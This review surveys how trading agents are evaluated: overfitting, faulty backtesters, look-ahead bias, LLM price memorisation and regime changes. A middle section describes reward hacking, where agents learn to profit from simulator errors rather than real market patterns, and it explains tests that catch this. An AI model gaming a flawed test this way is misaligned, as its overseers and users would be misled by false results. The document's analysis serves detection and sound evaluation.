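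Gort and colleagues used the procedure to screen reinforcement-learning agents in a historical test. They trained agents to trade ten cryptocurrencies, using prices from February to April 2022, and rejected any type of agent with a probability of overfitting above 10%. The test ran from May 1 to June 27, and the market crashed twice during that period. TD3 (a refinement of DDPG) and SAC are actor-critic methods. For the PPO agents, the labels in brackets show whether Gort and colleagues chose hyperparameters on many different combinations of validation periods, on each of five periods in turn (K-fold), or only on the period after the training data (walk-forward).

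| Agent | Probability of overfitting | Verdict | Return in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (combinations) | 8.0% | accepted | −35.0% |
| PPO (K-fold) | 7.9% | accepted | −55.5% |
| TD3 | 9.6% | accepted | −59.1% |
| PPO (walk-forward) | 17.5% | rejected | −49.4% |
| SAC | 21.3% | rejected | −59.5% |
| Equal amounts of each coin | – | – | −47.8% |

The results of Gort and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that less overfitted agents earn more. Their best agent lost much less than the others, but two of the three accepted agents lost more than the rejected walk-forward agent, and the one with the lowest probability of overfitting lost over half its money. The test covered only five agents and 58 days of falling prices, so the ranking may mostly reflect how many coins each agent happened to hold during the crashes. The test was also only partly out-of-sample, because all the agents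 sold everything when a volatility index passed 90.1, a threshold that Gort and colleagues took from the index's average during the two crashes in the test period.

### How much profit survives on new data

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, made a direct comparison in a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders. A TD3 agent made five passes through one hour of trading in one security. Byrd then tested it on the same hour and on thirty minutes later the same day. There were nine securities and five days of data, with 16 repetitions for each combination. These are the average profits per day:

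| Security | In-sample | Out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | $384.52 | −$14.79 |
| AMD | $837.20 | −$0.29 |
| Amazon | $763.00 | $165.66 |
| Google | $505.61 | −$93.72 |
| Intel | $17.61 | −$15.31 |
| Nvidia | $1,040.02 | $67.40 |
| Palantir | $137.06 | $76.08 |
| SPY (an S&P 500 fund) | $813.84 | $226.31 |
| Tesla | $164.09 | −$228.72 |

The agent made money on all nine securities in-sample but on only four out-of-sample. The second test was half as long, so profit could fairly have halved, but the average across the nine fell by about 96%. The remaining profit is hard to distinguish from zero. Apple's out-of-sample results had a standard deviation of $1,092, and all of them came from the same five days. Byrd also left out fixed trading costs, which would have reduced profits further. Byrd considered the result acceptable because the agent was meant for a study of social-media posts,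 not for beating the market.

Earlier research found a similar problem in ordinary trading programs. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 strategies from Quantopian, a website for writing and backtesting such programs, with their performance on new data. The backtests covered 2010 to 2015 and the new data ran from June 2015 to February 2016, according to LeCompte's summary, *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*. Individual measures of backtest performance explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in later performance, and strategies with higher annual returns in the backtest tended to have lower returns afterwards.

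Overfitting is probably not the only reason these backtests predicted later results poorly. A Sharpe ratio measured over nine months has a standard error of more than 1, so even a backtest without overfitting would predict it poorly. Five-year backtests without overfitting would explain about 9% of the variation in nine-month results if the strategies' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, and only about 1% if it were 0.25. The study clearly shows that investors could not have picked winners from these backtests, but it is weaker evidence that overfitting was the reason.

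Pippas and colleagues reviewed 167 publications and found that reinforcement-learning agents generally beat the benchmarks, in many countries and kinds of market, but they doubt that the evaluations were sound. Some papers gave the agent information that the benchmark strategy did not receive, and others tested only a few well-known companies that had already succeeded. Pippas and colleagues regard a Sharpe ratio above 3 as exceptional, yet Deng and colleagues reported 21.2 and Xu and colleagues 217.68. A trader who always knew whether the next day's price would rise or fall, and bet the same amount every day, would have a ratio of about 21 if returns followed a normal distribution. Pippas and colleagues mention two possible causes of such numbers, overfitting and trading at a price the agent has only just observed.

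### Walk-forward tests, averaged seeds and frozen holdouts

A walk-forward test trains an agent on one period, tests it on the next, then moves both periods forward and repeats, so no agent is tested on prices it trained on. Liu and Yang trained on ten years of prices, tested on the following year and moved forward a year at a time. Their test years ran from 2000 to 2020 and included booms and crashes, which addresses Gort and colleagues' complaint that a single validation period may contain only one kind of market.

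A researcher who dislikes the result of a walk-forward test can change the agent and run the test again. After many rounds, the design fits the test years, even though no agent was trained on the years it was tested on. The result also comes from a series of agents retrained every year, so it is weak evidence of how long the latest one will keep working.

To reduce the effect of the seed, Liu and Yang trained networks from five seeds and averaged their portfolio weights. If the differences between seeds are independent, averaging five cuts the random variation by a little over half. Choosing the best of five instead raises the score by about 1.16 standard deviations through luck alone. In *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, where the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratio across seeds was as high as 1.70, that could add about 2 to the ratio. But averaging doesn't remove an accidental pattern that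 all five networks pick up, which can happen because they learn from the same prices.

If a researcher fixes every detail in advance and tests only once on untouched data, called a holdout, N is 1 and the result needs no correction for picking the best of several trials. Bailey and colleagues are sceptical of holdouts in practice. Researchers usually know what happened in the period they hold out, and this can influence the design even if they never run the test. Holding out recent prices also removes what may be the most relevant training data. Short holdouts are unreliable too. Over one year, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has a 31% chance of showing a negative ratio, and one with a true ratio of zero has a 16% chance of showing a ratio above 1.

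MohammadpourAzari, Zarei and Fazli (2026) reported a strict version of this test in *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions*. They developed a method on 24 stocks, using a statistical forecasting model rather than a reinforcement-learning agent. Before looking at the returns of 82 other stocks, they fixed the model, its settings, the statistical test and the decision to trade against the forecasts. From 2017 to 2025, the resulting portfolio grew 0.43% a year more slowly than one that held equal amounts of every stock. The p-value was 0.83, so a rule with no advantage would do at least this well about 83% of the time.

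A similar portfolio without the bets lagged by 0.27% a year, so the bets cost only about 0.16%. Trading with the forecasts would also have lagged, by 0.30%. MohammadpourAzari and colleagues labelled this second result exploratory because they had already seen how the first rule performed. The forecasts had not improved returns on the original 24 stocks either, so this isn't a case of a strong backtest failing on new data. Because the new stocks covered the same years as the old ones, the test also can't show how the rule would do in a later market.

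The cleanest way to test a strategy is on prices that do not yet exist when it is designed. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk for presenting a strategy at a conference and promising to publish its results six months later. Nobody could have fitted the strategy to prices from those six months, but the period is so short that the Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 1.4.

None of these methods can correct a faulty backtesting program. *MadEvolve* points out that its training and test periods use the same backtest logic, so a fault in that logic would affect both. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) adds that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple testing yet have materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs.

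## How can an error in the simulated market look like profit?

If an error in a backtest makes certain trades look more profitable than they are, a learning agent will tend to make those trades. This is a form of reward hacking in which the agent exploits the test instead of the market. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising machine-learning results, including cases where a program satisfied the literal terms of its task by breaking the intended limits of its training environment.

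An error is often easier to learn than a real pattern, because a faulty rule for filling orders can produce a profit on nearly every trade. A person who writes a trading strategy by hand might never come across the error, but a program that tries millions of trades probably will.

### Future data in the observations

Look-ahead bias means making a decision with information that was not yet available. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) lists several ways to do this by accident, such as attaching the wrong time to a piece of data, using a company's restated accounts for dates before the restatement, or rescaling data with figures calculated from the whole record.

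The rescaling error is easy to overlook. Designers often convert each price to a number between 0 and 1, where 0 is the stock's lowest price in the data and 1 its highest. Suppose a stock rises from $1 in 2000 to a peak of $100 in 2020, and the program uses a logarithmic scale. When the price first reaches $50, the agent observes 0.85. The stock has never been higher, but only its peak is scaled to 1, so the price is certain to rise further before the data ends. An agent can learn to buy any stock that is at a record high but below 1, and to bet more the further below 1 it is.

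### Trading at the closing price

Some backtesters let an agent observe the day's closing price and then trade at that same price. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that a trader who waits for the closing price before deciding normally cannot trade at that price.

For example, suppose a stock is always worth $10.00. The bid is $9.98 and the ask is $10.02. The last trade of each day is equally likely to take place at either price, so the recorded close switches between them at random. An agent with $1,000 holds 100 shares after a close of $9.98 and is short 100 shares after a close of $10.02.

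If the backtester fills orders at the close, the agent gains $4 each time the close switches, because it trades 200 shares at a price 2 cents better than their value. The close switches on about 126 of the year's 252 trading days, so the agent earns about $504, a return of 50%. On an exchange, the agent would have to buy at $10.02 and sell at $9.98, and the same trades would lose about $504. If the backtester filled orders at the next day's close, the average profit would be zero, because that price is equally likely to be high or low.

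The error also creates an apparent profit when the stock's value changes. If the value moves at random by about 1% a day, an agent that buys after every fall in the closing price and sells short after every rise still appears to earn about 8% a year. An agent can learn this rule from the prices alone.

*Time your hedge with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues, 2020) tested agents on historical data with and without a one-day delay between observing prices and trading. The agents chose among four hedging strategies, which tend to gain when stocks fall. The best agent gained 193.8% in total without the delay and 81.8% with it. All eight versions did worse with the delay, and four went from a gain to a loss. Some of the difference may come from real information going out of date, but a fund manager who needs a day to change positions could not have earned the extra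 profit.

### Fills, price impact and costs

On an exchange, a limit order to buy at $49.90 fills only if somebody sells at that price, which is most likely when the price is falling. A backtester that fills every limit order gives the agent shares it would have missed on an exchange because the price rose. The agent can then learn to offer very low prices and still buy everything it wants.

Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, tested twelve trading policies on the same artificial prices, first with immediate, complete fills and then with delays, partial fills and price impact. On a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical and around 0 means they are unrelated, their similarity was 0.82 in calm markets and 0.21 in volatile ones, although the margins of error overlap. None of the policies had trained on these fill rules, so the experiment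 does not show how far a learning agent would exploit them.

If the backtester ignores price impact, the profit from a correct forecast grows in proportion to the size of the order, so the agent learns to trade as much as the program allows. Olby, Bacalum and colleagues (2025), in *Right Place, Right Time*, fitted a more realistic formula to two days of trading in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index futures:

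price change = λ × Q^0.7

Here Q is the excess of buying over selling in one second and λ is a constant. If a single buyer's orders follow this curve, doubling them moves the price about 1.6 times as far. The cost of that movement, which is the price change multiplied by the quantity, becomes about 3.3 times as large while the gain from the forecast only doubles, so orders beyond a certain size lose money. The omission hardly matters for small accounts in busy markets. Xue's $100,000 accounts, for example, moved prices by well under 0.01%.

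If the simulator sets trading costs too low, the agent learns to trade too often. Suppose it trades its whole account once a day and gains an average of 0.05% per trade before costs. If the simulator assumes a cost of 0.02% per trade, the agent appears to earn about 7.6% a year. If the real cost is 0.10%, it loses about 12.6% a year.

Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, checked 75 trading tests, mostly of systems that use large language models, and found that 51% deducted no trading costs, 40% charged a flat rate and 9% estimated costs from data. Zhang sells research tools in this area but has published the data behind the counts. Deducting only exchange fees may not be enough. *AutoQuant* (2025) tested one set of cryptocurrency signals with different costs, and the fees-only version still overstated performance. Researchers can also set costs too high. *Measurement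 Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study of $1.7 trillion of institutional trades in which real costs were about a tenth of common academic estimates. An agent trained with costs that are too high may miss profitable trades.

### Stock lists without failures

Survivorship bias comes from testing only on companies that lasted. None of these companies goes bankrupt during the test, so an agent can learn to buy more of any stock that crashes. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the bias distorts returns by 0.1% to 0.9% a year. Xu and colleagues warn that estimates from mutual funds do not apply directly to tests on a few stocks. The effect could be much larger if researchers choose today's biggest companies, since most of them became big because their shares rose. *Look-Ahead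 Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2008) shows that choosing stocks with hindsight can distort results even for buy-and-hold and random stock picking.

### A return of 55.51% a year

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (Wang and Zhang, 2021) trained five actor-critic algorithms on the daily prices of 20 large American companies from 2000 to 2018 and tested them on 2019 and 2020. A second version retrained each agent on all earlier data before each part of the test period. The table gives annual returns, followed by Sharpe ratios.

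| Algorithm | Trained once | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 20.47%, 0.82 | 29.83%, 0.99 |
| PPO | 27.89%, 1.09 | 32.16%, 1.30 |
| DDPG | 55.51%, 1.38 | 29.82%, 1.09 |
| TD3 | 42.00%, 1.37 | 41.89%, 1.27 |
| SAC | 38.95%, 1.33 | 40.44%, 1.28 |

All ten agents made money, and the choice of stocks may explain much of that. Wang and Zhang chose the largest companies in the S&P 500 that had complete price records from 2000 to 2020, so every company had to survive the test period. They acknowledge this bias. They don't give the date of their size ranking, but a ranking from the end of the period would favour stocks that had risen during the test. They compared the agents with the S&P 500, but a portfolio with equal amounts invested in the same 20 stocks would have been a better comparison because it would have shown how much of the profit came from the choice of stocks.

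The DDPG result is also fragile, since retraining on newer data nearly halved the return. Wang and Zhang suggest that DDPG is hard to tune for every retraining. But a Sharpe ratio measured over two years has a standard error of about 0.7, so the difference between 1.38 and 1.09 could easily be chance. Wang and Zhang list the short test and the lack of results across seeds as limitations. The retrained A2C and DDPG agents also have almost identical returns and exactly the same maximum drawdown, 33.52%, but different Sharpe ratios. This is unexplained and could be a coincidence or a reporting error.

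The agents observed closing prices, and their reward was the change in portfolio value. The paper does not state the trading costs, the price at which orders filled, or whether the rescaling of prices to between 0 and 1 used data from the test years, so a reader can't tell whether the 55.51% also includes profit from errors in any of these.

Li, Kim and colleagues show how much the choice of stocks can matter. They ran tests on prices from 2004 to 2024, including those of companies that had since left the stock exchange. A PPO agent earned 28.2% a year on Tesla but averaged only 3.3% on randomly chosen stocks, compared with 6.7% for buying and holding them. A2C, SAC and TD3 earned between 1.4% and 3.7% on the random stocks.

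### Language models that remember prices

Some trading agents use a language model to interpret news or choose trades. The model's training text, which runs up to a cutoff date, may describe what prices did during the backtest. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares rose about 318% the day after it announced a $765 million government loan. A model trained on reports of the jump can "predict" it from the headline, even if the backtester supplies no later news. A reinforcement-learning agent trained with the model's forecasts as an input will learn to rely on them too heavily.

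In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose knowledge cutoff is October 2023. They compared the agents' results in six months of 2021 and six months of 2024, two periods in which the market rose by almost the same amount. In the 2024 period, after the cutoff, total returns were 50% to 72% lower and Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower. In a separate test, three language models scored between 85% and 93% on different types of questions about past prices and market events. The agents also made the same prediction 69% to 82% of the time when the researchers altered the news, prices and other inputs.

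The fall in returns alone does not prove that the agents relied on memory. Xu and colleagues note that market conditions also differ before and after a cutoff, and that six months is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio reliably. The other two tests make memory a more likely explanation, although an agent that ignores altered inputs may instead have a fixed bias for or against each company.

Other researchers train similar models on text up to different dates, so that only some have read about the test period. In *DatedGPT* (2026), later text raised the Sharpe ratio of a news-based strategy from 3.20 to 3.65 with one model and from 0.86 to 1.46 with another. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that a model without later text reached a ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. They conclude that at least 54% to 62% of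 the apparent forecasting ability was genuine. They also report that telling a model to ignore later events does not stop it from using them.

A model's memory of the test period does not guarantee profit either. Li, Kim and colleagues tested FinMem and FinAgent, two of the agents from *Profit Mirage*, on their 2004 to 2024 data, most of which predates GPT-4o's cutoff. On randomly chosen stocks, FinMem lost 0.1% a year and FinAgent gained 4.5%, both less than buying and holding. FinMem's developers had reported a 61.8% gain on Tesla over about six months. In reruns over the same months, FinMem gained 19.9% with one version of GPT-4o and 5.3% with another.

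Few researchers control for what a model may remember from its training data. In Zhang's audit, 51 tests may have overlapped with that data. In 50 of them, the researchers did not test after the training cutoff, trade live, or use a model trained only on earlier text.

### Finding and fixing the faults

Point-in-time data records what people could have known on each date. Liu and colleagues' FinRL-Meta library withholds company accounts for the quarter ending in June until 1 September, although Apple published its figures for that quarter of 2022 on 28 July. For *FinanceHarness*, Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026) built an archive of more than 100 million articles that hides everything published after each question's date, and they discard any run with a detected leak. These methods control what the agent can look up, but not what a language model learned in training. Testing only on dates after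 the model's training data ends solves that problem but leaves only a short price record.

Designers can also test the backtester. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* replaces a future price with a recognisable false value and checks that it does not appear in the agent's observations. Other tests check that orders fill at the next opening price and that rewards don't use later data. *When Alpha Disappears* (2026) switches on one error at a time, keeping the stocks, dates and costs fixed, to measure how much false profit each error adds.

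Another test is to run policies that cheat on purpose. The closing-price rule from the example above should lose money on random prices, so if it makes a profit, the fill rule is wrong. A policy that places enormous orders can reveal missing price impact, and one that trades at every step can reveal missing costs. Designers can also train the agent itself on random prices, where no forecast has any value, and investigate any consistent profit. The agent may find faults that the designers did not think to test for. Xu and colleagues say that tests on artificial data can expose errors but can also give false alarms, and a failed test does not identify the cause.

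Fonseca's program checks trading code for look-ahead without running it. It caught all 33 leaks in a test set, while a common method that compares two runs missed 18. But it rejects some sound code, and Fonseca proves that no checker can certify every trading program.

Reactive simulators can supply the missing price impact. Olby and colleagues run a simulated market twice with the same random numbers, once with the agent's orders and once without, and attribute the difference in price to the agent. This estimate depends on the simulated traders, which they calibrated on just two days of data. In *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an execution agent clearly beat all three simpler methods in a simulated market with 2,000 random traders, but clearly beat only one of them in a market with six traders that followed recent price movements. Simulated traders can also respond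 in predictable ways that real traders would not repeat, and an agent can learn to profit from those responses.

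## What happens when the market changes regime?

A trading agent that learned a real pattern, rather than overfitting to an accidental one, can still lose money when the pattern stops. A regime is a period in which prices follow roughly stable statistical patterns, and a regime change is a shift to different ones. Researchers call markets that shift like this non-stationary. Hoque and colleagues name changes in traders' behaviour, regulation, technology and the wider economy as causes. Trading programs can also cause shifts, since a profitable strategy earns less as more traders adopt it.

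Out-of-sample tests often catch overfitting but can miss an agent that will fail when the regime changes. On new prices from the same regime, an overfitted agent does poorly, while an agent that has learned a real pattern keeps making money until the regime ends. Once an agent starts losing money, overfitting and a regime change are hard to tell apart, because both produce good results on old prices and bad results on new ones.

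### A trend that reverses

Suppose a stock rises or falls by 1% every day and repeats the previous day's direction with probability 0.55. The best policy is to follow the trend, buying after a rise and selling short after a fall. It gains 1% on 55% of days and loses 1% on the other 45%, so it earns 0.1% a day on average before trading costs. Its annualised Sharpe ratio is about 1.6, which is very good.

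Then the probability that the next day's price moves in the same direction as the last drops to 0.45. The policy still bets that the latest move will continue, so it wins on only 45% of days and loses an average of 0.1% a day for as long as the new regime lasts. The best policy is now to bet against the latest move.

The owner cannot recognise the change quickly, because losing days were already common. Suppose the owner knows that the chance of a losing day is 45% in the old regime and 55% in the new one, starts checking on the day of the change, and at first considers the two regimes equally likely. Each losing day multiplies the odds in favour of the new regime by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each winning day divides them by the same amount. To keep the chance of a wrong conclusion at 5%, the owner waits until the odds reach 19 to 1 in favour of either regime. Losing days must then outnumber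 winning days, or the reverse, by at least ln 19 / ln(0.55/0.45), which is about 14.7, so the owner needs a lead of 15 days.

After a real change, the wait ends with losing days ahead by 14.7 in 95% of cases and winning days ahead by 14.7 in the other 5%, so losing days are ahead by an average of 13.2 when it ends. Their lead grows by an average of 0.1 a day, so the wait averages about 130 trading days, or six months, and by then the policy has lost about 13%. Statisticians call this procedure the sequential probability ratio test, and no other test with the same error rates is faster on average.

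Weaker patterns lead to even larger total losses. If the probability falls from 0.52 to 0.48, the policy loses only 0.04% a day, but the test takes about 830 trading days, so the losses add up to about 33%. In a real market, the owner also doesn't know when to start counting or what the new pattern is.

### Why the network gives no warning

A policy network calculates an action from an observation without checking whether the pattern it learned still holds. In the example, the agent observes only whether the stock rose or fell yesterday. Both observations were common in training and remain common after the change. The stock still moves 1% a day and rises on half of all days, so its average return and volatility also stay the same.

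A critic with fixed weights would also keep predicting the rewards of the old regime. The owner could compare those predictions with actual rewards, but detecting the change this way takes as long as counting losing days. An agent that keeps learning while trading may also adapt slowly. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) notes that standard algorithms are slow to unlearn an early advantage.

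Sometimes the observations do change. *FineFT* (2025) describes a sudden shift in Bitcoin's technical indicators in autumn 2022. The agents observed no economic news, so they had no direct information about its cause. A network still produces an action when its inputs are unlike anything in its training data, and *FineFT* warns that this makes agents dangerous to use if they cannot recognise the limits of their ability.

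Market makers face a similar problem when orders become one-sided. *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) simulated hidden regimes in which buy orders were either more likely or less likely than sell orders. In one run, with regimes lasting about 60 orders, a trading program that had made steady profits when orders were balanced had large drawdowns. It kept filling one-sided orders, so its position repeatedly reached the inventory limit of eight units.

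### Agents in the markets of 2022 and 2025

*When Valid Signals Fail* (Yang, 2026) tested whether information from news helps an agent through a market shock. A language model read each company's daily news and filings and scored them for sentiment, importance, novelty and conflicting signals. PPO agents trained on data from 2023 and 2024, then traded 20 large American stocks and an S&P 500 fund in a historical test. The first half of 2025 included a tariff shock, and the second half was calmer. The table gives the average Sharpe ratio and return over five seeds.

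| Inputs added to prices | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01, −5.0% | 0.81, 11.3% |
| News scores | −0.41, −16.4% | 1.00, 13.0% |
| Economic indicators | −0.01, −6.2% | 1.10, 16.0% |
| Both | −0.27, −13.9% | 1.04, 15.1% |

Agents given news scores did worse during the shock and better afterwards. Yang concludes that valid signals help an agent only when the market resembles its training data. But none of the added inputs made a statistically significant difference in the first half, and the gain from using both in the second half had a p-value of 0.49. Results also varied widely between seeds. The agent without added inputs had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.01 in the first half, but one of its five seeds reached 1.16.

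The evidence that the signals were valid is also weak. In the training years, the average correlation between each score and the stock's return over the next five days was between 0.01 and 0.04. Yang chose the language model's instructions based on their performance in January 2025, which is part of the first test period. In February, before the April market crash, the correlation was negative and the predicted direction was right only 25% of the time. The scores may have stopped working before the crash, or may never have worked reliably, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a regime change from overfitting.

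*Mitigating Bias in Low-SNR Financial Reinforcement Learning via Quantum Representations* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test. Agents trained on prices from 2013 to 2018 ran unchanged until the end of 2023, trading Apple, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and two index funds. By August 2021, standard SAC agents had gained 117% on average and PPO agents 152%, compared with 89% for a buy-and-hold benchmark. A version of SAC with a simulated quantum circuit gained 195%. This period included the crash of March 2020, so a fixed policy can survive a shock absent from its training data.

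All the agents suffered drawdowns in 2022. Liu and colleagues show the drawdowns in a chart without giving figures, and note that their quantum version stayed ahead of the others. All six assets fell that year, so any agent that mostly held them would have lost money, and the losses don't show that a learned pattern had stopped working.

### Periodic retraining

Retraining lets an agent learn a new pattern, but only once it has enough new data. Suppose the agent in the example retrains every day and follows whichever pattern was more common in its data. If it uses the last 252 trading days, it will follow the old trend until about half of those days come from the new regime. This takes about 126 trading days, during which the agent loses about 13%.

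A 63-day window cuts the delay to about 32 days and the loss to about 3%. But it contains so little data that even in a stable regime the agent would choose the wrong direction about 21% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the longer window. After ten years of trends, an agent that keeps all its old data would need about ten years of reversals before it stopped betting on trends.

Historical results for retraining are mixed. In Wang and Zhang's test covering 2019 and 2020, it raised the returns of three algorithms and lowered those of the other two. Those years contained only one major crash.

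### Choosing the recent winner

Another approach is to keep several agents and use whichever has done best lately. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading*, describe a well-known version from 2020. Every three months they retrained a PPO, an A2C and a DDPG agent on a growing price history. The agent with the highest Sharpe ratio over a three-month validation period then traded 30 large American stocks for the next quarter. They tested this method on historical data from January 2016 to May 2020.

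| Strategy | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly winner | 70.4% | 1.30 | 9.7% |
| PPO | 83.0% | 1.10 | 23.7% |
| A2C | 60.0% | 1.12 | 10.2% |
| DDPG | 54.8% | 0.87 | 14.8% |
| Dow Jones index | 38.6% | 0.47 | 37.1% |

Choosing the agent type with the best recent Sharpe ratio produced the best Sharpe ratio overall but a lower return than PPO alone. The chosen type had the best Sharpe ratio again in the following quarter in 6 of 17 cases, compared with about 5.7 expected from choosing at random among three agents, which suggests that the selection involved little skill. The backtest also let agents see a closing price and then trade at it, which can create false profits.

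A separate rule handled the one major crash in the test, in early 2020, by making all the agents sell everything when a turbulence index passed a threshold. The index measures how unusual the day's returns are, given the stocks' average past returns and how they usually move together. It is useful in a crash, but it would not detect the change from 0.55 to 0.45. The stock in that example moves 1% every day in both regimes, so the index would not change.

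### Detecting a change and switching agents

A simple way to detect a regime change is to set an alarm that goes off when the drawdown reaches a limit. In the example, suppose the policy bets the same amount every day and its account is at its peak when the regime changes. For each limit, the table shows the average time from the regime change to the alarm, and how often the alarm goes off while the old pattern still holds.

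| Drawdown limit | Delay after the change | Average loss by then | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 days | 6% | 254 days |
| 15% | 107 days | 11% | 911 days |
| 20% | 156 days | 16% | 2,788 days |

A lower limit detects the change sooner but raises more false alarms. If the owner reverses the policy after a false alarm, it loses 0.1% a day instead of earning 0.1%. With a 15% limit, discovering the mistake takes another 107 days on average, so the false alarm costs about 11% in losses and another 11% in missed profit.

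In *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching*, Asadi and Safabakhsh (2026) trained five agents with different algorithms and tried to choose between them by looking further back than the agents' latest results. Their system finds the three past periods most similar to the last 22 trading days and looks up how each agent did in the five days after each period. A language model reads these records and chooses which agent will trade next.

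The test covered 30 assets in each of three markets. The table gives total returns. The last column shows the best result any single expert achieved trading alone, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Market | Similar past periods | Best last five days | "Best fixed expert" | Best single expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrencies | 71% | 69% | 68% | 76% |
| Stocks | 34% | 33% | 26% | 38% |
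| Currencies | 4.3% | −0.4% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Using similar past periods beat using the last five days in all three markets, but by a wide margin only in currencies. The comparison with the "best fixed expert" is hard to interpret because that expert returned 26% in stocks, although each of the five experts returned between 29% and 38% when trading alone. Asadi and Safabakhsh do not explain the difference.

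Each test ran once, over 55 weeks for cryptocurrencies and 88 weeks for the other markets, with no count of how many regime changes occurred. The results also depended on the language model. Replacing Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B with Google's Gemma4-31B cut the return on stocks to 25% and turned the gain on currencies into a small loss.

Asadi and Safabakhsh also prove that, under certain conditions, adding a new expert cannot make the system worse. Suppose every estimate of an expert's performance is wrong by at most ε. If one expert's estimated performance exceeds another's by more than 2ε, the first expert must be better, because the two errors together cannot exceed 2ε. A system that switches only when the gap is that large therefore never switches to a worse expert.

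The weakness is that ε must cover the largest error in any market, including new ones. On validation data, the language model's estimates were wrong by about 11% on average. The largest error must be at least that big, so a safe switch would require an estimated advantage of at least 22%. A system that waits for such a large advantage will often stay with the wrong expert after the market changes.

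### Training for the worst periods

Robust training tries to produce a policy that does acceptably in many regimes, so that nobody has to detect a change. Wood, Roberts and Zohren (2026), in *DeePM*, trained a neural network to choose positions in 50 futures and currency contracts. The network learned directly from its trading results after costs. Its training objective combined the Sharpe ratio over the whole period with a measure that emphasises the worst periods:

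SoftMin = −τ × ln [ average of exp(−S / τ) ]

S is the Sharpe ratio in each period of about three months, and τ (tau) sets how strongly the worst periods count. Suppose the ratios in four periods are 1, 1, 1 and −1. Their ordinary average is 0.5, but with τ at 0.2 the SoftMin is −0.72. The network can therefore improve its score much more by reducing losses in the bad period than by increasing gains in the others.

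Wood and colleagues retrained the network every five years and tested it on prices from 2010 to 2025. The Sharpe ratio after costs was 0.93 with the SoftMin term and 0.68 without it. A harsher version, with τ at 0.05, reached 0.83, perhaps because it gave too much weight to the single worst period in its training data. The SoftMin term also raised the maximum drawdown from 13% to 16%. Wood and colleagues explain that the network trained without the term traded much less often, holding positions for about 18 days instead of 7.

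The test covered a poor decade for trend-following, then the pandemic and the later rise in inflation and interest rates, so it included only a few large shifts. The 0.25 improvement in Sharpe ratio is about as large as the standard error of a Sharpe ratio measured over 16 years. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because both versions traded the same markets in the same years. From 2020 to 2025, the full system had a Sharpe ratio of 0.79, compared with 0.37 for a passive portfolio. Its average return was 1.84 standard errors above zero, slightly below the usual threshold of two for statistical significance.

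Robust training avoids false alarms but gives up profit in good periods. In the example, an agent that cannot tell the two regimes apart gets its best worst-case result by holding cash, because any bet on or against the trend loses money in one of them. The agent can do better only if it finds a pattern that holds in both regimes.

The worst periods in the training data may also be milder than the next crisis. In 2020, Spooner and Savani addressed this by training a simulated market maker against an adversary that changed market conditions to reduce the market maker's profit. Such an adversary can create conditions that have never occurred, but only those the simulator can represent.

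### Planning with a price forecast

*Plan Before You Trade* (Go, Deb and Banerjee, 2026) adjusts a trained policy every day while it trades. A separate program forecasts prices for the next 50 days. The system calculates what the policy would earn if the forecast were right, with a penalty for uneven results, and changes the network to increase that amount. It then makes one day's trades and repeats the process with a new forecast.

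Go and colleagues compared adjusted and fixed versions of five kinds of agent in historical tests on 28 large American stocks and 22 currency pairs, using data from 2023, 2024 and 2025. Planning raised the return in 28 of 30 comparisons and the Sharpe ratio in 27. On stocks, it raised the average annual return from 13.4% to 23.6% for the PPO agents and from 12.9% to 36.3% for the TD3 agents. Buying and holding the stocks returned 14.7%, more than any of the fixed agents. Planning also raised the average maximum drawdown on stocks for all five kinds of agent, including from 9.9% to 12.4% for PPO.

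The 30 comparisons cover only two markets over the same three years, and all the agents in each market used the same forecaster, so they are not 30 independent tests. Go and colleagues did not count regime changes, although 2025 included the tariff shock. They acknowledge that three recent years are too few and that the method needs testing in more regimes.

They also varied the quality of the forecasts by mixing in actual future prices, which no trader could know. With the weakest of these forecasts, planning did not help every agent. Once the forecasts explained 5% of the variation in price changes, planning raised the Sharpe ratio in all 30 comparisons, but real forecasts are rarely that good. Larger adjustments to the policy helped when forecasts were informative and hurt when they were weak, as with stocks in 2024.

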